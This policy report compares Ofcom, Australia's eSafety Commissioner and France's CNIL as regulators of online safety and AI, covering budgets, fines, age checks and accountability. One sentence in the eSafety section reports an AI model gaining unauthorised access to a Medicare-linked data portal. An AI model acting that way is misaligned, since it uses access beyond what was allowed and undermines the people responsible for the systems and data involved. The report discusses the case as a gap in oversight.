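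Ofcom's spending on broadcasting fell only from £29.4 million to £28.6 million last year, counting its work under the Media Act 2024, which updates the rules for public service broadcasters. Ofcom records that work under a different heading, and without it spending fell by 16%, from £25.9 million to £21.7 million, which makes broadcasting look like the area hit hardest. Ofcom also finished new rules for the wholesale broadband market, ran a spectrum auction, fined Royal Mail £21 million for late deliveries and closed 65,968 complaints about television and radio.

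Ofcom shows a few signs of strain. It took 15 weeks on average to publish a decision after a consultation closed, up from 14 the year before. The share of its consultations that came with an explicit impact assessment fell from 94% to 88%, and broadcasting and online safety accounted for eight of the nine that lacked one. Changes this small could easily come from a different mix of cases. The budgets and output together give little evidence that online safety has displaced older work, though they don't show the quality of that work, which the National Audit Office long ago criticised Ofcom for failing to measure.

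Online safety regulation has benefited in some ways from being placed in Ofcom, which already had economists, lawyers used to defending decisions in court, and long experience of researching how people use media. One of its studies, which closely follows people's media habits, is in its twentieth year. A new agency would have had to build this expertise while writing its first rules.

Ofcom must also consider economic growth when it regulates, but growth does not outrank its other duties. The effect is easy to see in the older sectors, where Ofcom loosened the rules on commercial radio and relaxed Royal Mail's delivery obligations. It expects the Royal Mail change to save the company between £250 million and £425 million a year. In online safety, the main visible result is a digital service that helps businesses understand what the Act requires of them. The duty has not stopped Ofcom from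 adding rules. Of its 75 major statements in 2025/26, 13 increased regulation and five reduced it.

Some campaigners still distrust the emphasis on growth. The Online Safety Act Network, which works with more than 70 charities, campaigners and academics, begins the general points in its *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7* with Ofcom's claim that good regulation can foster innovation and investment. Campaigners have some reason to worry, because Ofcom's general principles also commit it to a "bias against intervention", which is less suited to child safety than to markets where competition protects customers. The growth duty's influence on online safety is hard to trace because measures that officials decide not to propose leave no published record.

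### Investigations and unpaid fines

The theory of mission conflict predicts that officials will favour work whose results are easy to count. There is some evidence of this within Ofcom's online safety work, but not in how Ofcom balances online safety against post or broadband. Ofcom opened investigations into nearly 100 services in 2025/26, more than 80 of them pornography sites. An investigator can establish fairly quickly whether a site has an age check, but needs far longer to show that a large platform's recommendation system pushes harmful videos at children or that its risk assessment understates the danger.

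Incentives are not the only explanation. The age-check duty for pornography is one of the Act's simplest, and the government's stated priorities include small but risky services. Ofcom has also put pressure on the biggest platforms by other means. It reviewed more than 100 risk assessments and got Snapchat to improve its own. It also wrote to the six services British children use most, including TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, with four demands on matters such as grooming and children's feeds.

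The results so far are mixed. All ten of the most popular pornography sites have introduced age checks, and visits to such sites from Britain have fallen by a third since July 2025, although Ofcom is still working out how much of the fall comes from children. On the wider aim, EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports Ofcom's finding that exposure did not change significantly in the first nine months of the child safety duties. Nine months is a short time to change what large platforms recommend, but children's exposure is the outcome that matters most, and Ofcom deserves credit for measuring it.

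In July 2026 a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into the Act. The committee said there was evidence that the law was "not working as well as it should" and planned to examine Ofcom's pace, interpretation and enforcement, according to *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny* (Figueiredo, 2026). Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, gave evidence on 15 September, and members asked him how many fines companies had paid.

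In *Online Safety Act*, his follow-up letter of 6 October, Griffiths (2026) reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. In its other sectors Ofcom deals mostly with companies that have British licences, offices and bank accounts, and it collected £47 million in penalties in 2025/26. Most of the online services it has fined are small and based abroad. Some have deliberately registered in places that require little information about a company's owners, and a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, since they usually have British assets that Ofcom could pursue.

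A fine may change a company's behaviour even when it is unpaid. AVS Group, which runs 18 adult sites, introduced a new age-check process after a £1 million fine, and in September Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine on a pornography provider that had by then put checks in place. But fines will deter companies less if they learn that nobody collects the money.

Ofcom's strongest tool is a business disruption order, by which a court can cut off a site's income or require broadband companies to block it in Britain. At present Ofcom can apply only while a service is breaking its duties, and not because of an unpaid fine. A site can therefore block British visitors for a while, escape the order and later reopen. Griffiths suggested several changes to the committee:

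- Courts could make orders against services that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again.
- Failure to pay a fine could be enough for an order.
- In urgent cases Ofcom could seek an interim order on reasonable suspicion of a breach, where it now needs almost as much evidence as for a full one.
- An order could extend to copies of a blocked site without another court hearing.

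He also raised the idea of letting Ofcom order urgent interim steps itself, with safeguards, because the court process is slow even at its best.

Blocking over an unpaid fine would be the most contentious of these. An order would change nothing for British visitors if the site has already shut them out, but if the site has added age checks and stayed open, it would deprive adults of a lawful service to collect a debt. Parliament could let courts cut off a company's British income first and block the site only if that fails.

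### Who can correct Ofcom

Ministers can set Ofcom's general direction but can't decide its cases. They appoint its chair, and since July 2025 a government statement has set out five priorities for online safety, such as building safety into a service's design and acting quickly on new risks. Ofcom must take these into account and explain each year what it did about them. Its taskforce on small but risky services came out of that process.

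Ofcom also writes codes of practice, which list measures that platforms can take to meet their duties. A platform that follows the code counts as complying, but one that uses another method has to show that it works. Ofcom sends each draft to the minister, who normally has to lay it before Parliament and can order changes only for a few exceptional reasons, such as national security. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced tougher measures as new rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) shows that Ofcom only submitted draft amendments to the minister that day, so Parliament had not yet considered them.

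Parliament's role can be small. In Hansard's *Motion to Regret* (2025), Lord Clement-Jones criticised Ofcom's children's codes for failing to deal adequately with feedback from charities and victims' groups. Such a motion records disapproval but does not block anything. He tabled it in May, but the House did not debate it until the end of October, three months after the children's duties took effect.

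Committees and courts do more to hold Ofcom to account. Ofcom appeared before 18 select committees and all-party groups across the UK in 2025/26, and the Lords inquiry produced the figures on unpaid fines. In February 2025 the television channel GB News won a High Court case against Ofcom over politicians who present programmes, and Ofcom rewrote its guidance. Companies can challenge online safety penalties in the Upper Tribunal, which reviews whether Ofcom acted lawfully and reasonably but does not decide the case afresh.

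Ofcom's breadth weakens one of these checks. A minister or committee that lost confidence in Ofcom's leaders over online safety could not replace them without also changing who runs broadband, post and broadcasting regulation. Any merged regulator would have the same problem.

### Slowness and free speech

Critics who call Ofcom slow can point to the timetable of the Online Safety Act. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and the first duties took effect in March 2025. Further duties for the largest and most influential platforms depend on a register of services that Ofcom must draw up. The UK government's *Communications Act 2003 fourteenth report* gave July 2026 as the date for the register and 2027 for the duties. A Commons committee had earlier blamed the law itself. *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, quotes the committee's verdict that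 the Act was "already out of date" because it dealt poorly with generative AI.

Ofcom replies that investigations take months because companies must have a chance to answer, and that a rushed decision would be overturned on appeal. That is a fair point about fines, but it explains less of the delay in writing rules. Ofcom took an average of 23 weeks to publish online safety decisions after consultations closed, compared with 15 across all its work. Online safety rules are probably harder to write than most, but telecoms and spectrum decisions took about as long, so this may be Ofcom's normal speed on complicated subjects. That speed is more of a problem for online safety because chatbots change faster than broadband networks.

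The opposite complaint is that the Act endangers free speech, since a company facing a fine of 10% of its revenue may delete lawful posts to be safe. Ofcom answers that it has to weigh the effect on expression before it seeks to block a site, and that it won't seek blocks routinely. Its cases give the critics limited support, as most have concerned pornography, file-sharing services used for child abuse images and a suicide forum. Even 4chan, an anonymous message board and the case where the speech issue is most obvious, was fined for lacking age checks and a risk assessment, not for particular posts. But these cases would not show platforms removing too much of their own accord, which is the harm the critics mostly fear.

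Both sets of critics want Ofcom to finish the register sooner. The Free Speech Union (2026), a campaign group, published a protest from its founder, Lord Young, and a number of editors and politicians, who said Ofcom's delay was holding up duties to protect journalism. These include a fast complaints process for people who think a platform has wrongly blocked their work. The duties that protect speech are therefore among the last to take effect.

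### Working with the privacy regulator

Ofcom's main formal link with Britain's other digital regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has no legal powers of its own. Ofcom budgeted £1.1 million for the forum in 2025/26, including an AI advice service, or about 0.5% of its total budget. The money mostly helps businesses. The forum has piloted a hub where innovators can get advice from several regulators at once, is testing a digital library of regulation, and held an event on responsible generative AI for 200 people in March 2026. Its members also scan for new technologies together.

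Age checks are the best test of cooperation between Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, because the same facts fall under two laws. In March 2026 the two regulators issued a joint statement on age checks that reinforced a common and flexible approach, so a company can look for one method that satisfies both. The statement is useful and cost far less than a merger would, but it does not settle disagreements between the regulators. If a company chose a weaker check to protect privacy and Ofcom found it ineffective, each regulator would still apply its own statute, and a tribunal might have to resolve the conflict.

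On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office as the privacy regulator, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The law used to place all the office's powers in the commissioner alone, but a board of executive and non-executive members now shares responsibility for decisions. The regulator's duties and powers stay the same. The commission began work with an interim chief executive, seven new non-executive members and no permanent chair.

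The new board lets ministers give each regulator a seat on the other's board, which would be cheaper than a merger because neither would have to move offices or combine computer systems. Britain does something similar in finance, where the heads of the conduct and solvency regulators each help to govern the other's organisation. A shared board member could raise a conflict over age checks before either regulator published its rules.

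The forum and the joint statement are a reasonable substitute for a merger in providing guidance, but a poor one when something has gone wrong for a particular person. Ofcom has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety, although it does deal with complaints about television programmes. A parent worried about a companion chatbot can complain to the Information Commission about the child's data, but a report to Ofcom can at most add to the evidence for an investigation. Merging the two bodies would not fix this unless Parliament also gave the new regulator a duty to handle individual complaints about online safety.

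A merger would do even less to improve oversight of AI models. The Information Commission can examine how a developer used personal data in training, and Ofcom may soon examine the risk of illegal output. Neither has a general mandate to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models but is not a regulator.

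## Australia's eSafety Commissioner: a single-purpose online safety regulator

Australia's eSafety Commissioner regulates online safety and, unlike Ofcom, does not also regulate phone networks, broadcasters or the postal service. The title refers to both an office and the person who leads it, and the law gives the powers to the person. Julie Inman Grant, who previously worked for Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe, has been commissioner for about ten years. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces privacy law, and no Australian agency yet has a general mandate over AI models. Canada is considering nearly the opposite arrangement.

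### From cyberbullying to under-16 accounts

Parliament created the role in 2015 as the Children's eSafety Commissioner, with power to act when a platform failed to remove serious cyberbullying of a child. It extended the role to Australians of all ages in 2017, and in 2018 added penalties for people who share intimate images without consent. The Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, extended the commissioner's powers to serious abuse of adults and let the commissioner regulate how companies run their services, as well as individual posts.

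| Power | How it works |
|---|---|
| Removal notices | A service or a person must take down particular material, usually within 24 hours |
| Codes and standards | Industry bodies draft codes for the commissioner to register; if a draft is inadequate, the commissioner can write a binding standard instead |
| Transparency notices | A company must answer questions about how it meets safety expectations set by the government |
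| Minimum age rules | Certain social media platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts |

The age rules took effect on 10 December 2025. A platform that breaks them faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and the courts set the amount, according to the Australian Government's *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026). Ofcom, by contrast, imposes its own fines.

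Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact* (2026) reports that platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that December and more than 310,000 others by the end of March. These figures count accounts, not children, and a child can have several accounts or open a new one. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update, found that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed. Some had also sent messages encouraging children who had already given an age under 16 to try a check.

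On the day it published the update, eSafety confirmed that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. *Government to hand more power to eSafety Commissioner* (2026), an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, put the share of children still using social media at 80% and called the policy a failure by the government's own standard. That judgement depends on what the rules were meant to achieve, but eSafety's findings suggest that the number of removals overstates the rules' effect.

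### Staff, money and dependence on ACMA

The commissioner makes decisions independently, but the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, employs the office's staff and provides much of its administration. The government set up the office under ACMA in 2015 to avoid building a new agency for a small job.

eSafety's job is no longer small, and the government's 2023 budget raised its base funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. The government has also funded some new tasks separately. If each employee costs about A$200,000 including overheads, the base funding would pay for a little over 200 people. It is worth roughly £21 million, less than a third of what Ofcom budgeted for online safety in 2025/26. The gap is narrower per resident, but funding per resident is a poor measure of what eSafety needs, because TikTok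 is no easier to investigate in a country with fewer people.

Taxpayers fund eSafety, so platforms cannot influence it through fees, but ministers can influence it through the budget they propose. Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, reviewed the Online Safety Act for the government in 2024. She recommended that industry pay for eSafety and that it eventually become a standalone agency. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) only "noted" both ideas, meaning ministers had not decided, but it supported giving the regulator an adequate legal team, corporate management and IT.

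### How eSafety reaches AI without an AI law

Australia has no general AI statute, but eSafety has applied its existing powers to AI products. In 2023 it refused to register the industry's draft code for search engines because Google and Microsoft had just announced plans to build generative AI into search. The industry's revised code, which took effect in March 2024, covers AI-generated results, including synthetic child abuse material.

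The commissioner also rejected two other drafts and wrote standards to replace them. One of these, in force since December 2024, applies to generative AI services at high risk of producing the worst illegal material and to websites that distribute AI models for download. With this standard, eSafety regulates closer to the AI models themselves than Ofcom has. Websites that host models must have and enforce terms against this kind of misuse, even if they run no chatbot.

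Companion chatbots came next, under codes that took effect on 9 March 2026. The codes require services to keep children away from pornography and other age-restricted material, and they cover chatbots that can have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. They also address disordered eating, so they probably cover the advice to skip meals in this report's opening example, which the British Act doesn't cover.

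eSafety has used transparency notices to get facts that companies would not otherwise publish. In March 2025 it reported Google's answers to one such notice. Over about 11 months Google had received 258 user complaints that people had used its Gemini model to make terrorist deepfakes, and 86 about AI-generated child abuse material. Google was checking Gemini's output against known child abuse images but not against known terrorist material. These were unverified complaints, but they gave the public some idea of how people misused a leading model. In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to the companies behind four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of suicide.

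Action against sexualised images has had clearer results. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs, had drawn about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Some of the users had made images of schoolchildren. By late November the company had blocked Australian users. In the same period Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, tightened its terms after eSafety raised concerns about models hosted there. The Federal Court also ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women. eSafety was later one of many regulators that responded to sexualised images generated by Grok.

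The warning to the nudify company relied on the standard for illegal material, and the case against Rotondo relied on the Online Safety Act's ban on sharing intimate images without consent. The law now provides a simpler power, removal notices aimed specifically at fake nude material. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft released in September, let people challenge these notices before a tribunal.

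### A duty of care that covers chatbots

Parliament passed that bill in November 2026, as So (2026) reports in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. It made a larger change by requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks their services create, instead of waiting for harmful material to appear. According to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, the duty applies to social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, with extra obligations to protect under-18s. The bill the government introduced in October included penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

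Australia has therefore legislated for chatbots while Britain is still consulting on them, although Britain passed its own risk-based law three years earlier. The draft bill was open for comment for only two weeks. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) noted that the new regime would replace the existing codes and standards. The AI rules that eSafety spent three years building may therefore be in force only briefly, and companies that have just adapted to the March codes will have to adapt again.

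The duty concerns harm to users, and a chatbot company can probably meet it with filters and age checks. It is less clear whether eSafety could use it to question how a developer trained the underlying model. Inman Grant seems to recognise this difficulty. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that, as she marked ten years in the job, she argued that regulators need the skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems directly because they can't rely on company assurances to know whether safeguards work. Doing this would be expensive for an agency with about 200 people.

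### Courts and tribunals

A single commissioner can decide quickly, and it is clear who made the decision. But no colleague can outvote the commissioner or publish a dissent, so the quality of outside review matters more than it would for a board. Four disputes show how that review has worked.

In April 2024 a teenager stabbed an Assyrian bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney. eSafety ordered X, formerly Twitter, to remove 65 posts of the video. X hid them from users in Australia, but people could still see them abroad, or in Australia by using a VPN, so eSafety went to the Federal Court. In May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide the posts worldwide. He reasoned that a worldwide ban would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, which Parliament could not sensibly have intended. eSafety dropped the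 case in June.

eSafety ordered X to remove a post in which Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner, attacked an Australian transgender man. It classed the post as adult cyber abuse. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace an official's decision with its own, cancelled the order in July 2025. The tribunal accepted that the post was offensive but not that Elston had intended to cause serious harm, and the law requires that intent.

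eSafety often alerts a platform to a post through the platform's own reporting system without issuing a formal notice. After X received such an alert and hid a post by the activist Celine Baumgarten, eSafety argued that it had made no decision for the tribunal to review. In February 2025 the tribunal disagreed, finding that the alert amounted to a removal notice.

eSafety fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to properly answer a transparency notice about child abuse material. X argued that it had no duty to reply because eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter Inc., which had since merged into X. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025.

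Informal alerts raise the most serious accountability problem. They are fast, which matters to someone in distress, but if they don't count as decisions, the person whose post is removed has nobody to appeal to. Rickard recommended that the law state plainly that informal requests are legitimate, and the government supported this in principle. The rule would be better if eSafety also had to tell the post's author about the alert and publish how many alerts it sends.

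eSafety's losses concerned its reach over speech, while its win concerned its power to obtain information. That is encouraging for AI oversight, which depends heavily on making companies answer questions. But review is slow. Elston waited more than a year for a decision on one post, by which time few people would still have wanted to read it. A court can also only correct a decision afterwards, and doesn't provide the second opinion that might have prevented it. A three-member commission might well have decided to fight X over the worldwide ban too, but a member who wanted to do so would first have had to persuade the other two.

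Rickard also proposed lowering the threshold that decided the Elston case. An abusive post would only have to be menacing, harassing or seriously offensive and likely to have been "intended to have an effect" on an adult. The government noted the idea but warned that it could be burdensome and counterproductive. The tribunal's decision therefore still limits the commissioner's power over speech.

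### Parliament, the minister and the missing commission

Senate committees question eSafety regularly, but governments can ignore their recommendations. A Senate committee that examined the under-16 rules recommended delaying them until June 2026. The rules began as planned in December 2025, and the government formally replied the following March. Opinion on wider scrutiny divides partly along party lines. According to The Spectator Australia's *The Liberals finally get tough on the eSafety Commissioner* (2025), Labor and the Greens blocked an inquiry into the commissioner's powers before the opposition's communications spokeswoman called for one.

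In mid-2026 the government proposed doubling penalties and giving eSafety stronger powers to demand documents about the age rules. A Senate committee backed the bill in August and compared the document powers with those of Australia's competition and corporate regulators. *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) reports the objections. X wanted a clearer legal trigger because eSafety could demand material about a service that only "may be" covered. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the bill but warned that the powers could apply to parents and children, and suggested statutory limits. Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, criticised the committee for recommending no changes.

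Unlike eSafety, the competition and corporate regulators are commissions, in which several people share responsibility for decisions. In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, Rickard (2024) recommended that eSafety become a commission too. It would have a chair, a deputy chair and one other commissioner, and could grow to nine members as its functions expanded. The law would require a mix of skills among them. She wanted the change to take effect at the same time as the duty of care.

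The government responded in April 2026, 18 months after the date on the report. It supported the commission in principle, promised to consider options and only noted the advice on timing. In October, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) still described the change as a possibility. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, 2026) lists the bill's main provisions under headings such as risk assessments, age assurance and penalties, and none concerns who runs eSafety. The regulator's powers have therefore grown before its governance has changed, which is the order Rickard advised against.

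McConvey calls Inman Grant the "outgoing" commissioner. Her latest five-year term began in January 2022, so ministers must soon fill the post. Appointing another single commissioner for five years would give them a reason to put off the commission again, but a short appointment would avoid that.

The duty of care has given ministers more say. Under the Australian Government's May 2026 plan, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the minister would make the binding rules or direct eSafety to make them, and Parliament could strike them down. This is more democratic than codes that industry drafts and one official registers, because voters can remove a minister, but it also lets a politician shape the rules on lawful speech. The Liberal Party, the main opposition party, raised this fair objection to the September draft in *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current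 form* (2026). Rickard had proposed that the commissioner write the mandatory rules, which would have given ministers less influence over them but put still more power in one person's hands, at least until a commission existed.

### Age checks and the privacy regulator

The under-16 law splits oversight of age checks between two regulators. eSafety decides whether a platform's checks work well enough, and the OAIC enforces limits on the data they collect. A platform must delete information gathered for an age check after using it, and may not make government identity documents the only option.

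The OAIC and eSafety disagreed before the law took effect. *Social media ban prompted warnings about privacy claims from Australian regulator* (Sinha, 2026) describes documents, released under freedom of information laws, which show that the OAIC warned eSafety in September 2025 against too broad an approach to age checks in its draft guidance. Two divisions of a combined regulator could have had the same disagreement. This one was not public at the time, but because the agencies were separate, it produced letters between them that a journalist could later request. Internal emails at a merged agency might be harder to find.

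Their memorandum of understanding formalised an existing relationship. The two heads signed it on 30 January and 4 February 2026, and the agencies announced it in April. Under OAIC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the agencies will meet at least once a year, consult each other on guidance where time allows, and pass on complaints that belong with the other. A parent who complains to the wrong office therefore shouldn't have to start again, although the agencies must consider whether to ask for the parent's consent before sharing the complaint. The agreement is not legally binding. Disagreements go from liaison officers to their managers and then to the two heads, and no one else can decide the matter if the heads disagree.

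The agencies' guidance has fitted together reasonably well since then. When the March codes extended age checks to more services, the OAIC published its own advice on keeping the checks proportionate. In July eSafety commented on the OAIC's draft children's privacy code and offered to help companies understand where the code overlaps with online safety law. This cooperation is useful, but companies still have to read two sets of guidance and decide how to satisfy both.

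eSafety, the OAIC, ACMA and the competition regulator set up the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) in 2022. Its members have written joint papers on the models behind generative AI and, in May 2026, jointly called for minimum standards for handling complaints on digital platforms. DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which the heads of the four regulators signed between 28 May and 2 June, allows them to share information, second staff to each other and take joint action. But a member can decline a request for information "for any reason", unless the law requires otherwise, and can leave on 14 days' notice.

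The government cited this forum when it put off Rickard's suggestion that ministers consider a central regulator for online harms. The forum can help regulators share information, but it can't do a central regulator's job because it can't make them act on that information.

### What focus has gained, and what falls between agencies

Because eSafety has a single mandate, it has never had to choose between child safety and broadband policy, and it has applied its powers to new products quickly. Although Inman Grant came from the industry she regulates, which is normally a warning sign of regulatory capture, eSafety has fined X, fought it in court and opened investigations into services owned by Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok.

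The government had promised YouTube an exemption from the under-16 rules. TikTok, Meta and Snap objected, Inman Grant advised against it in June 2025, and ministers dropped the exemption the following month. Because the platforms compete with each other, an agency with one mandate heard the opposing interests that Macey expected broader agencies to hear. Ministers also wanted the ban to look tough, which helped end the exemption.

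The gaps appear in problems that don't involve harmful material. Australians who lose an account or a dispute with a platform still have no ombudsman, because the government only noted that recommendation as well. No agency examined advanced models for dangerous capabilities. This mattered in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. None of the forum's four members had a clear mandate to investigate why. A rapid review afterwards recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents.

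On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies instead of adding the work to eSafety. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. The choice makes sense given the expertise required, and it avoids giving the commissioner another large power.

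However, it does add a boundary. A companion chatbot built on a frontier model would come under eSafety for its answers to children, the OAIC for the conversations it stores, and the new body for the underlying model. If a small company adapts a mid-sized open model instead, the new regulator may have no role, because the announced standards are for frontier companies. eSafety could still act on the chatbot's answers, but it would need the technical staff to find out why the model produced them.

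## CNIL: a privacy authority taking on AI

The French government wants to give much of the country's AI oversight to an existing body, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), founded in 1978, whereas Australia plans a new regulator for frontier AI. CNIL enforces privacy law and some DSA rules on advertising and the profiling of children. Adding AI oversight would make it a combined regulator without any merger.

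### How privacy law came to cover AI models

The French Parliament created CNIL after an outcry in 1974 over SAFARI, a government plan to link its files on every citizen through one identification number. CNIL's remit extends to AI because developers train models on huge collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, and a model can memorise and repeat some of this. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that the GDPR therefore applies to many trained models, as well as to the data used to train them.

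Developers cannot ask everyone who has ever posted online for consent, so most rely on another of the GDPR's legal grounds, "legitimate interest". It allows them to use data without consent if the purpose is legitimate, the data is necessary for that purpose, and the effect on people's rights is not disproportionate.

CNIL published a recommendation in June 2025 on how the legitimate interest test applies to AI. Suppose a start-up wants to train a customer service chatbot on posts from public web forums. Building a better product is a lawful purpose, so the start-up easily meets the first condition. For the second, it has to ask whether fewer posts, or posts without usernames, would be enough. The third depends on whose posts they are, because a model that repeats what people wrote could harm members of a cancer patients' forum much more than members of a home repair forum. The start-up can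 help its case by filtering out sensitive material, avoiding sites that block automated collection, and letting people object before training begins.

According to CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the authority set up an AI department in 2023, and six people now work there. CNIL has published a checklist and 13 practical guides on developing AI systems, and it consulted companies, researchers, unions and campaign groups on the guides.

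Guidance is of limited use to someone who wants their details removed from a model, because the developer can't simply look up a person's details in a trained network and delete them. Open models make this harder, since anyone can download one, adapt it and publish the result. In December 2025 CNIL released an experimental tool that traces which open models descend from which others, and updated it in August 2026. It is also building software that tests whether a model contains personal data. Its partners in that project, called PANAME, are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria and PEReN, a government team of data scientists. CNIL has done more hands-on work with models than Ofcom or eSafety, although only on one kind of problem.

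CNIL also runs sandboxes, in which its lawyers and engineers advise a few projects closely for some months. The law still applies in full to these projects. The AI sandbox helped the national employment service France Travail, the city authority Nantes Métropole and the Paris public transport operator RATP. The work covered questions such as what counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision and how to limit the data that generative AI uses. Because all three are public bodies, the sandbox gives little indication of how CNIL would deal with a commercial AI laboratory.

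### Three cases that involved AI

CNIL's best-known AI penalty is against Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a face search engine built on them. In October 2022 CNIL fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting the data of people in France and delete what it had already collected, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 CNIL added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. Like many of the sites Ofcom has fined, the company had no local office or assets a regulator could easily reach.

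The city of Nice wanted to use software to analyse images from its street cameras and spot cars parked illegally outside schools. CNIL decided in May 2025 that this was unlawful, and in January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the city's appeal. French law allows cameras in public streets but not systematic automated analysis of their images. CNIL stopped an AI system without needing an AI law, and it could act before the system had harmed anyone.

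The largest case took far longer. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly because Uber's software had cut drivers off from the platform. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European base in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. Privacy law evidently applies to algorithmic management, but a driver who lost work in 2020 waited six years for the result.

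Most of CNIL's own fines concern subjects other than AI. It imposed 83 sanctions in 2025, worth €486.8 million. Fines of €325 million for Google and €150 million for Shein made up 98% of that total, and both cases were mainly about cookies, the small files that track people across websites. The Google case also covered advertisements placed among users' emails. CNIL seems willing to punish large companies, and it has no financial reason to go easy on them because taxpayers fund it and the fines go to the state.

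### Six AI specialists and 20,150 complaints

In 2025 CNIL had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million (about £26 million), which is less than a third of what Ofcom spent on online safety alone. It spent €26 million on pay, and after fixed running costs it had about €500,000 left for new projects. It received 20,150 complaints and dealt with 18,123, so its backlog probably grew by about 2,000. Organisations reported 6,167 data breaches, and CNIL carried out 323 inspections.

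CNIL gained six posts in 2025. Two went to complaints, one to inspections and sanctions, two to the secretariat for work including online fraud filtering and communications, and one to informing the public. The AI department got none, although CNIL was preparing that year for the largest expansion of its duties since the GDPR. CNIL gained no new posts in 2026.

The multitask model predicts this drift towards countable work, but the cause here is probably the law rather than vanity over published figures. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if an authority ignores their complaint for three months, but nobody has a similar right to an audit of an AI model, so managers are pushed towards complaints. A legislature that adds AI to a privacy authority could counter this by reserving some money for technical work, as Ofcom's separate industry fees reserve money for its older sectors.

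CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that the authority's budget had been stable between 2024 and 2025 and that staff numbers had barely changed. In the same few years, CNIL acquired tasks under the DSA, the AI Act and EU rules on political advertising and data sharing. Denis welcomes the wider role as a way to keep digital regulation consistent, but CNIL notes that shared tasks create extra work because staff must consult other regulators on matters that CNIL used to decide alone.

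### What independence rules out in a merger

Ministers control CNIL's budget but may not tell it what to decide. Article 52 of the GDPR requires every data protection authority to act with "complete independence", and an authority's members may not take instructions from anyone. Each authority must have adequate resources and a separate public budget. It must also choose its own staff, who answer only to its members. Under Article 53, a government can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job.

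The EU's Court of Justice explained what complete independence means in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in 2010 under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Germany's state governments oversaw the authorities that policed companies' use of data. Germany argued that these authorities had to be independent only of the companies, and that government oversight merely ensured that their decisions were lawful.

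The court disagreed because a government can have its own interest in the outcome, for example if it wants tax officials to use a private database or a company matters to the local economy. An authority that knows ministers can review its decisions may also adapt to their wishes before anyone gives an order. The risk of such influence was enough to break the law, so the European Commission did not have to show that any minister had interfered.

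Germany also argued that a body outside government control was undemocratic. The court answered that elected politicians can still appoint the authority's leaders, define its powers and require it to report to parliament, and that courts can review its decisions. CNIL works roughly this way. Four of its 18 members are serving members of Parliament, and six come from the highest courts. CNIL appeared at 20 parliamentary hearings in 2025.

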